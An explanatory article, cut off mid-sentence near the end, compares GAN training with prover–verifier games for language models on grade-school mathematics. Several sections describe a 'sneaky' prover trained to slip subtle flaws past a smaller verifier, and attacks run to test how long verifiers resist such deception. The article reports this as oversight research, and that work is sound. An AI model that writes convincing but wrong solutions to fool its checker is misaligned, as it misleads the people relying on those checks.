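# What GAN training teaches about training language-model provers against verifiers

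## What are GANs and prover–verifier games, and why compare them?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, most often images. The discriminator outputs the probability that a sample came from real data rather than from the generator. The generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator gives a high probability, while the discriminator is trained to give those samples a low one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

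A prover–verifier game also pairs a producer with a judge. The prover, in recent work a large language model, writes out a solution to a problem. The verifier, usually a smaller model, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The motive is safety, because language models produce more and more work that people struggle to check, and a model that learns to write for a weak checker may also write in a way people can follow. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) provides some evidence that checking is a problem. When researchers trained a model on mathematics problems for correct answers alone, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions.

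GAN researchers have spent years finding out what goes wrong when the judge is itself a network in training. Work on language-model provers is newer and much more limited, and the two experiments described below both use school arithmetic. The GAN literature could therefore help predict problems in prover training. How well it does so depends on details of the two set-ups, which differ more than their similarities suggest.

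### How a GAN trains

Write $G(z)$ for the sample that the generator makes from a noise vector $z$, and $D(x)$ for the probability, according to the discriminator, that a sample $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues put both networks' aims into one expression:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator assigns real samples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it assigns generated samples a probability near 0. The discriminator's updates raise the sum. The generator's updates lower it through the second term, the only one that contains $G$. The generator therefore learns about the real data only through the discriminator.

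Nobody has to label the samples in this game by hand, because the training program takes each one from either the data set or the generator and can label it by source. These labels don't indicate a sample's quality.

In each round of training, the program draws a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real examples, runs the discriminator on the real examples and on the generator's output, and shifts the discriminator's weights a little in the direction that raises the sum. Then it draws fresh noise, runs it through both networks, and shifts the generator's weights a little in the direction that lowers the sum, leaving the discriminator unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator updates per generator update but used one in their experiments because it took the least computation. They wrote that training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much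 computation and, on a finite data set, would make it overfit.

The generator's update works by backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight in a network affects the final number. The computation starts at the discriminator's output, runs back through the discriminator's layers to the image, and from there into the generator:

$$\frac{\partial \log D(G(z))}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial \log D(x)}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x = G(z)} \cdot \frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta_G}$$

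where $\theta_G$ stands for the generator's weights. The first factor on the right has one entry per pixel. For a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, that makes 784 numbers, each giving the direction and strength with which a change to one pixel would change the verdict.

The formula above uses $\log D(G(z))$ where the minimax expression has $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, because the minimax version gives the generator almost no signal early in training, when it has most to learn. At that stage the generator's samples are bad and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Suppose $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, and let $a$ be the discriminator's raw output before it is converted to a probability. The slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, or about $-0.01$. Goodfellow and colleagues instead have the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$, whose slope is $1 - D$, here 0.99, which is roughly a hundred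 times as strong. This version is called the non-saturating loss. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) justifies this loss only as a way to give the losing network a usable gradient, and notes that the game is no longer zero-sum.

### From yes-or-no questions to grade-school mathematics

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover–verifier game for neural networks. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true answer. The prover sends the verifier a message, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier answers "yes", whatever the true answer is. The two players therefore have the same goal when the true answer is yes and opposing goals when it is no. In one test, the verifier had to say whether a 10-by-10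 image contained a blue plus sign, but it could process only part of the image and relied on the prover's message to know where to look. Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier to be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applies the idea to language models that write whole solutions. Completeness now means that the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and soundness means that no prover of the same class can get the verifier to accept an incorrect one.

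The researchers started with grade-school word problems with known numerical answers and added 100,000 synthetic examples. A program gives each solution a correctness label by comparing its final answer with the known one, whoever wrote the solution. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct. The researchers split the problems in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

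Each round opens with the verifier. The researchers sample solutions from the prover and balance them so that half are correct. The verifier gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $V(x,z)$, and training raises

$$\log \sigma\big(V(x, z_{\text{correct}}) - V(x, z_{\text{incorrect}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The verifier thus learns to rank right above wrong for the same problem. A small penalty on $V^2$ keeps the scores centred on zero, which comparisons alone would leave open.

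Then the verifier stays fixed and the prover trains. The prover is a single model with two prompts, one for a helpful role and one for a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it should write a clear, detailed explanation. In the sneaky role, it should also include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. For each problem and role, the model writes a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get a centred score. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1. A solution that scores above average gets its centred score as a reward if it fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and minus that score if it does not.

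Suppose four helpful solutions have centred scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the first and third are correct. Their rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct but still gets −1 because it is less convincing than average. If the model had written the same four solutions in the sneaky role, the rewards would be −2, 1, −1 and −1. Kirchner and colleagues chose this scheme to put convincingness ahead of the role. They also tried two other rewards. One puts the role first, giving the verifier's score when the solution fits the role and −2 when it does not. The other drops the roles and gives only the verifier's score.

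The next round replaces some of the older solutions in the verifier's training data with solutions from the new prover. Both models go back to their initial weights, so only this changed mixture carries over between rounds. It still includes solutions from the initial prover and every earlier round. Training the judge on its opponent's past and current output is called replay. A round of prover training lasts thousands of steps. Some runs had a fixed length of 4,000 or 8,000 steps, while others stopped once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. According to OpenAI, training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer produce incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

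The procedure is still in use. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a variant on small open models. One model solves the problem, and a second, trained against the verifier, rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check.

### Learning from a score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Backpropagation cannot pass through that draw because a token can't be changed by a small amount. A pixel can be made a thousandth brighter, but there is no token a thousandth of the way from "seven" to "eight". Kirchner and colleagues give this as their reason for training the prover with reinforcement learning.

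The usual tool is the policy gradient, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely using only their scores. If $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes solution $z$ to problem $x$, and $R(z)$ is the reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

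In practice the model writes some solutions, each gets a reward $R$, and the update raises the probability of each solution in proportion to its reward. The judge can be a network, a calculator or a person, because the update doesn't require knowing how $R$ depends on the text. The drawback is that the updates are noisy. If every reward is positive, the update pushes every sampled solution upwards, and only the differences between the pushes are useful. Most practical methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward.

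Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model in 2024, takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each solution gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a common arrangement in which the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from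 Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias by giving extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a brilliant step or a careless one.

Kirchner and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO limits how far a single update moves the model. GRPO keeps that limit but drops the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Kirchner and colleagues also subtracted the batch average from the verifier's scores, which is similar to GRPO's baseline. Kim and Lee subtract the average and then divide by the standard deviation.

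Both teams also add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty subtracts from the objective

$$\beta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this training. The point is to keep the model near its starting point, where its text still reads like ordinary text. How tight the leash is depends on $\beta$. Kim and Lee set it to 0.001. At that setting a solution that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 0.0023, against rewards of around 1, which is hardly a leash at all.

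Many recent systems have dropped the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which omits it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). The latter uses a fixed rule to decide the reward, and a model can do little to exploit a fixed check of a numerical answer. A learned verifier is easier to exploit, so these examples do not settle whether a prover can safely do without the penalty. GANs do not help answer this question, because a generator normally starts from random weights and has no earlier version worth staying close to.

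### What each producer learns from its judge

In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow called the generator's training "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", partly because the generator has access to the gradients of its reward as well as the reward itself. A prover gets only the reward. The generator of a 784-pixel digit gets 784 numbers from the discriminator, one per pixel, while a prover that writes a 200-token solution gets one number for the whole solution.

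Training can therefore reinforce only what the prover has already happened to write. A sneaky prover has to produce a convincing false argument by chance before training can make such arguments more common, whereas a GAN's generator can follow the gradient to an image that random variation would never have found. This would severely handicap a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained language model already writes plausible mathematics, so its random attempts start much closer to a convincing argument than random pixels do to a convincing image.

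This contrast comes from how today's language models generate text and isn't inherent to prover–verifier games. The toy provers of Anil and colleagues did receive gradients through the verifier. On the plus-sign task, the messages were vectors of real numbers. On a simpler task with 16 discrete symbols, the researchers used the Gumbel-softmax trick, an approximation that lets a gradient pass through a discrete choice.

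Something similar is now possible for text. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) used a 105-million-parameter model that refines a whole answer as a set of continuous vectors and turns them into tokens only at the end. They trained a second network, a critic, to predict from the unfinished vectors whether a checking program would accept the answer, then backpropagated the critic's prediction into the model. On Game24, which involves making 24 from four numbers, this raised accuracy from 44.0% to 58.2%, while a score-only method reached 47.4% with the same model. Results on Sudoku depended on the critic. A simpler critic reached 64.1%, below the score-only method's 67.9%, while one that makes a prediction at every token position reached 68.7%. The critic is also not an opponent to the model, since it only imitates a fixed program.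 Still, the claim that provers avoid some of the problems of GANs because they see only scores describes current practice, which may change.

### The correspondence, and where it strains

| | GAN | Prover–verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Generator | Prover, in a helpful or a sneaky role |
| Judge | Discriminator | Verifier, much smaller than the prover |
| Label | Source: real data or generator | Correctness: final answer right or wrong |
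| Signal to the producer | Gradient with respect to every pixel | One score per solution, combined with its correctness |
| Kept after training | Usually the generator alone | Helpful prover, sneaky prover and verifier |

The label row doesn't show the biggest difference, which is that a prover can change its label by getting the answer right, while a generated image is labelled "generated" however good it is. In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) recast a GAN as a reinforcement learning problem. The environment picks at random between a real image and the generator's, and gives a reward of 1 if it picked the real one. The generator can't influence the pick, so it can't increase its true reward, and Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial character of GANs to this. A helpful prover's interests, by contrast, partly coincide with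 the verifier's.

The last row affects how much error a team can tolerate. A GAN exists to produce samples, so a discriminator with blind spots is good enough if the pictures come out well. (Some GANs for classification are exceptions, because they keep the discriminator as the classifier.) Kirchner and colleagues keep all three products, including the verifier, so blind spots in the verifier make one of their products defective. They suggest using the sneaky prover as a source of flawed solutions for training models that find mistakes.

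The training schedules also differ. In a GAN, the discriminator changes after every small step of the generator, whereas a prover trains for thousands of steps against a fixed verifier.

Others have made this comparison before. Besides Pfau and Vinyals's paper, Goodfellow's tutorial has a short section on links between GANs and reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues compared the equilibrium of their game with that of a GAN and suspected that advances in GAN optimisation could help train provers and verifiers. Among recent language-model systems, *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) borrows its name from GANs. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses a critic that, like a GAN discriminator, classifies answers by source, in this case an expert or the model in training.

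Five problems recur in the GAN literature. Training can be unstable, oscillating or stalling as the two networks undo each other's progress. The discriminator can overfit, memorising its limited set of real examples and becoming unreliable on other samples. The generator can exploit artifacts, which are features that raise the discriminator's output without making a sample more like the data. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in the data, such as one dog from several angles. The discriminator can also forget, accepting a kind of fake it had earlier learned to reject.

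## Do the two games settle at the same point?

All five problems keep a GAN from the end state that its theory predicts, in which the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample and so does no better than chance. The intended end state of a prover–verifier game is nearly the opposite, with a verifier that gives every correct solution a 1 and every wrong solution a 0. Real training reaches neither ideal, and there is some evidence on how far it gets.

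### The discriminator's best answer

Hold the generator fixed. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the probability of sample $x$ in the real data, and $p_g(x)$ the probability that the generator produces it. The discriminator's training then raises

$$\sum_x \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data such as images. Each $x$ has its own term, and a flexible enough discriminator can maximise every term separately. Setting the derivative of one term to zero gives

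$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{p_g(x)}{1-D(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

If half the training samples are real, this is the fraction of all copies of $x$ that came from the real data.

Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this best response into the game's objective. The generator then minimises $-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$, where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and then $D^*(x)=1/2$ everywhere. They also proved that training converges to this point if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution improves in small steps. The proof assumes that training adjusts the distribution directly. Real training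 adjusts network weights, and for that case the paper reports good results in practice but gives no guarantee.

### Source labels and correctness labels

Suppose 80% of the reference text is type A, which happens to be correct, and 20% is type B, which is wrong. The generator starts by writing 20% A and 80% B, then gradually shifts.

| Generator's mix (A/B) | Optimal discriminator on A | On B | Ideal verifier on A | On B |
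|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

Only the generator changes from row to row, but the discriminator's scores change too, because the probability that a text came from the reference data depends on how often the generator produces the same text. At first the discriminator seems to check correctness fairly well. At equilibrium it can't distinguish A from B. In the last row, the generator is more accurate than the reference text, and the discriminator scores wrong answers higher than correct ones. Further training would push the generator back to giving one wrong answer in five.

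Even if all of the reference text is correct, a wrong answer can have any score at equilibrium. The optimal discriminator gives B a score of 0 as long as the generator sometimes writes B. Once the generator stops, B has zero probability under both the data and the generator, and the formula for the score becomes 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined outside the samples that the data or the generator can produce, so the equilibrium doesn't constrain B's score.

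The verifier's steady scores of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones also depend on its ability to tell the two apart. Suppose a verifier can detect only length. If 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones are long, and its training data contain equal numbers of each, its best score for a long solution is 0.8. If the sneaky prover then learns to make 80% of its wrong solutions long, the best score falls to 0.5, by the same formula as for the discriminator. Correctness labels therefore protect the verifier only if it can detect some feature that the prover can't reproduce in wrong solutions.

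Correctness labels can also accidentally act as source labels. After the first round, most correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful prover and most wrong ones from the sneaky prover. If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can fit the labels by recognising style. Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by training a very small discriminator to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They measured the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. This rose to nearly 1 in the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. In a successful run, then, a discriminator can do little better than guess which role wrote a solution, roughly as it would at the end of successful GAN training, but the verifier still has to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

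### Who moves first

Game theory has two standard ideas of what it means for a game to settle. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by committing to a strategy, and the other follows with its best response. The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the best result after the follower responds. For neural networks, a strategy is a set of weights.

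A GAN's ideal end state is a Nash equilibrium, but with real networks one may not exist. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives theoretical and numerical examples of GAN games without even a local Nash equilibrium. It proposes a different kind of equilibrium that keeps the order of play in $\min_G \max_D$, where the generator moves first and the discriminator responds.

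That order is a bad one for a prover–verifier game. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their yes-or-no game, varying who commits first and when the players see the instance (the particular question and its true answer). A good protocol here is both complete and sound.

| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
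| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players together, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
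| Instance, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question, its best strategy is to output the right answer whatever the prover sends, without checking anything. Ordinary training avoids this trivial verifier because the same weights have to handle many questions.

Flood-the-zone is the failure that most resembles a GAN. In the example Anil and colleagues use in their proof, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" when it is 1. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The prover can commit either to a message that reveals the input or to one that is always the same. If the message reveals the input, the verifier's best response is to answer perfectly, which means giving "yes" a probability of zero when the input is 0, and the prover's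 loss is infinite. If the message is always the same, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 1/2, and the prover's loss is one bit, so the prover does best by sending a message that carries no information.

So when the producer moves first, the judge ends at 1/2 in this game as well. The generator causes this by matching the data, whereas the prover does it by withholding information. The failure also depends on the shape of the loss. If the prover's reward were the probability of "yes", useless and useful messages would both earn 1/2 on average, and the prover would have no reason to prefer either.

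The coordination problem arises when the players choose their strategies simultaneously. Suppose the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends noise. The prover gains nothing by sending an informative message, because the verifier would ignore it, and the verifier gains nothing by paying attention to noise. Since neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, this is a Nash equilibrium.

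Letting the verifier move first removes both problems. If its rule has a gap, the prover's best response is to exploit it, which lowers the verifier's payoff, so the verifier does best with a rule that has no gaps. The prover's best response to such a rule is to send a real proof wherever one exists.

This equilibrium is hard to find because the leader's gradient has to include the follower's reaction. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that calculating this exactly is intractable for a large prover. Letting the follower learn much faster than the leader takes less compute. Kirchner and colleagues do roughly this by training the prover in long rounds, although their verifier learns from the prover's past responses and doesn't anticipate new ones.

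Anil and colleagues settled for searching for Nash equilibria, since every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. To test the verifier they found, they froze it and either kept training the prover or optimised the messages directly. On the plus-sign task, every "yes" from the frozen verifier was right against the retrained prover, and 99% were right against the optimised messages. When they trained a verifier with an always-cooperative prover, none of its "yes" answers was right under either attack. These are best-case figures, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs.

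According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the match between equilibria and valid proofs holds only under the restrictions that Anil and colleagues placed on the players, such as requiring provers to always send the same message for the same input. Without those restrictions, some verifier-first equilibria aren't valid proof systems, and vice versa. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the match by replacing each player's average loss with its worst-case loss over all inputs, whereas ordinary training minimises the average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly sorts earlier work by whether a guarantee limits false acceptance for every prover strategy or only the average error over some set of tasks.

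### What the theorem for language models assumes

Kirchner and colleagues extended the verifier-first result to whole solutions. Under their Theorem 1, a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. The theorem assumes that the possible provers include every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. It also assumes that any solution that fits the prover's role receives a higher reward than any that doesn't, and that among those that fit, a higher verifier score brings a higher reward.

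The proof shows why the provers have to be unrestricted. At equilibrium the verifier's loss must be zero, because a perfect classifier would achieve that. If the verifier still gave some wrong solution to problem 17 a score above zero, an unrestricted sneaky prover could switch to that solution, leave its solutions to other problems unchanged, and get a higher reward. No prover can improve its reward at equilibrium, so there can be no such wrong solution.

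Training can't change a neural network's answer to one problem without affecting its answers to others. A change of weights that produces a convincing wrong answer to problem 17 may make the wrong answers to a hundred other problems less convincing. If so, the average reward would fall and training would avoid the change. The verifier's weakness would then remain even though the game appeared to have settled. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and can represent only a subset of all mappings, and that nothing guarantees finding the equilibrium efficiently. They expect training to find an approximate, local equilibrium at best.

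Their preferred reward doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. It gives the helpful prover −1 for a correct solution that scores below average, the same as for a wrong one. The reward that puts the role first fits the theorem, apart from the range of the scores, but it worked worse. Under that reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds and rose only from the fifth. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly settled into distinct styles, and their small discriminator could tell the roles apart throughout. The theorem therefore helps little in choosing the reward, a fairly important part of the design.

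Kim and Lee proved a similar theorem for their version with a separate solver. They object to defining completeness so that the prover must solve every problem, since a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. In their theorem, equilibrium means that the rewriting model keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts it exactly when it is right. Their experiments also show that a trained prover can fall far short of solving every problem. A prover trained in roughly the manner of Kirchner and colleagues solved 22.3% of test problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved 57.0%. They suggest that the prover may have done worse partly because it lacked room to reason before writing its proof.

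### How competent trained verifiers become

If theory can't guarantee a sound verifier, the remaining option is to attack one and measure how long it resists. During training, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. The verifier may not have been the cause, because the sneaky and helpful provers share weights, and training one could have interfered with training the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers with no helpful role, using each of their three rewards, against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds.

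For the two rewards that use roles, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. For an attacker trained on the verifier's score alone, an attack counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%, meaning that training on the score had made it much worse at solving math problems.

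Attacks generally took more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds and against larger verifiers. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size (in pretraining compute). Against one a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds.

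Kirchner and colleagues also measured balanced best-of-$n$ accuracy. They took $n$ solutions to a problem, half of them correct, and checked whether the verifier gave a correct one the highest score. A GAN discriminator at equilibrium would score 50% on this test and an ideal verifier 100%. The test gets harder as $n$ grows, because a single wrong solution that outscores all the correct ones is enough to fail it. Accuracy rose over the rounds, which they take as a sign that the verifiers improved. But they tested each verifier on solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, so some of the gain may come from solutions that had become easier to judge.

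The researchers describe their attacks as "far from complete" and see no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover of the same class. They left out the standard attacks from adversarial robustness research. Surviving 8,000 steps mostly shows that the verifier has become harder to fool, and an attacker given more steps might still succeed.

Other experiments give similar but less detailed evidence. In Kim and Lee's training runs, the sneaky model needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first. Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification or contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. All the ways of interacting with provers that they tried gave modestly better final accuracy than training the verifier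 alone, and the best improved it by around 11%. Some of that advantage may reflect a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when they changed training so that the correct label sometimes replaced the verifier's guess.

### What a discriminator is worth after training

Trained discriminators don't reach their theoretical end state either, which makes them more useful than the theory suggests. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, used what the discriminator had learned to filter the generator's output. Rearranging the formula for the optimal discriminator gives

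$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}=\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}$$

which shows how much too rarely or too often the generator produces each sample. The method keeps a sample with a probability equal to this ratio divided by its largest value. In the earlier example, when the generator writes 20% A and 80% B, the ratios are 4 for A and 0.25 for B. The filter keeps every A and one B in sixteen. Out of 100 samples, 20 of type A and 5 of type B remain, which is exactly the 80/20 mix of the reference text. At equilibrium both ratios are 1, and the filter has nothing left to correct.

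On a toy data set of 25 clusters of points, the filter raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised the Inception Score from 62.36 to 76.08. This score is high when a separate classifier can confidently assign each image to a class and the images cover many classes. Azadi and colleagues suggest several reasons why the discriminator was still useful, including that training may stop too early and that flaws may be easier to detect than to avoid.

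However, they had to adjust the discriminator before using it. For ImageNet, they added a layer and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. On the toy data, a version that skipped the further training and discarded every sample below a threshold kept samples from only 4 of the 25 clusters. The filter is also specific to one generator, because the ratio compares the data with that generator's output. A verifier's task is harder because it should work on solutions from any prover of its class, including provers trained to fool it.

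Researchers have since developed several related methods for images, although *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) notes that they need a lot of computation. The approach has been less successful for text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) describes training a discriminator on a fixed generator's output and keeping only the samples it scored as most realistic. Even the best discriminator from a search of 100 configurations did not improve the trade-off between quality and diversity, and the paper advises against using the method to get high-quality text.

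## Has training text generators against a discriminator worked?

Until about 2019, it mostly had not worked. Ordinary language-model training usually beat text GANs. Since 2025, several groups have trained large language models against learned discriminators and reported clear gains. Both periods are relevant to prover training because text GAN generators and provers share two difficulties: they output discrete tokens, and the judge keeps changing during training.

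### Policy gradients for text

A text generator, like a prover, outputs tokens, and the discriminator's gradient can't pass back through the choice of a token. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by treating text generation as reinforcement learning. The generator picks one token at a time, and its reward, given once the text is finished, is the probability the discriminator assigns to the text being real. A policy gradient then updates the generator, as in prover training today.

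The discriminator could judge only finished texts, so its score didn't show which tokens deserved the credit. Yu and colleagues estimated the value of each token by having the generator finish the text $N$ times from that point and averaging the scores:

$$Q(y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}\big)$$

where each $Y^{(n)}$ is a finished text that begins with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_t$. Suppose the text so far is "The cat". If completions after "sat" average 0.5 and completions after "of" average 0.1, "sat" gets five times as strong a push. This feedback is finer than GRPO's single advantage per solution, but it is expensive. With 16 completions per token, a 20-token sentence requires about 300 extra texts.

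Before adversarial training, Yu and colleagues trained the generator by maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a language model, which raises the probability of each next token in human-written text. Adversarial training was supposed to fix a weakness of this method called exposure bias. A model trained by maximum likelihood is trained only on continuing human text, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. In adversarial training, the generator is trained on text it has generated itself.

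In one test, Yu and colleagues used training text generated by a randomly initialised network, the oracle, instead of text written by people. They could calculate exactly how probable any text was under the oracle. SeqGAN's texts were more probable under the oracle than those of a model trained by maximum likelihood alone. SeqGAN also did better on poems, speeches and music.

### Quality without diversity

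The oracle test is flawed because a generator can score very well by repeating one highly probable text. *Language GANs Falling Short* showed how much this matters by varying the sampling temperature, a number that divides a model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. Lower temperatures give cleaner but more repetitive text. At a temperature of zero, a model trained on news wrote the same sentence about share prices every time.

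The table gives the average negative log-probability of each model's texts under the oracle, so lower is better. RankGAN, LeakGAN and IRL are successors to SeqGAN.

| Model | Oracle score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

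The maximum-likelihood model comes last at its normal temperature. When its temperature is lowered to 0.4, it beats every GAN without further training. At 0.001 it has the best score in the table, even though it produces only a single sequence. The GANs' apparent lead may therefore have come largely from producing less varied text, as the maximum-likelihood model does at lower temperatures.

A fairer comparison measures quality and diversity at many temperatures, then compares the models' quality at the same level of diversity. On news sentences, the researchers measured quality with BLEU-5, which reflects how many five-word runs also occur in real text, and diversity with Self-BLEU-5, which is high when a model's sentences resemble one another. LeakGAN had the best quality of the published GANs, with a BLEU-5 of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.51. The maximum-likelihood model at a temperature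 of 0.8 was better on both, at 0.32 and 0.41. Over the whole range of temperatures, the maximum-likelihood model beat every GAN in the comparison on news text.

The comparison was fair to the GANs. The researchers built their own GAN from the improvements in earlier papers and tried 300 configurations of it, compared with 50 of the maximum-likelihood model. In the oracle test, the best GAN configurations had the smallest learning rate and a lot of pretraining, so the most successful GANs were the ones that adversarial training had changed least.

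BLEU is a crude measure. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) showed that a simple statistical model of five-word sequences scores almost as well on BLEU-5 as real text, although its sentences are very poor. But the conclusion about GANs did not depend on BLEU, because *Language GANs Falling Short* reached the same result when separate language models scored the text.

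De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also removed the pretraining. Earlier text GANs had barely done better than chance without it. Their system, ScratchGAN, relied on three things:

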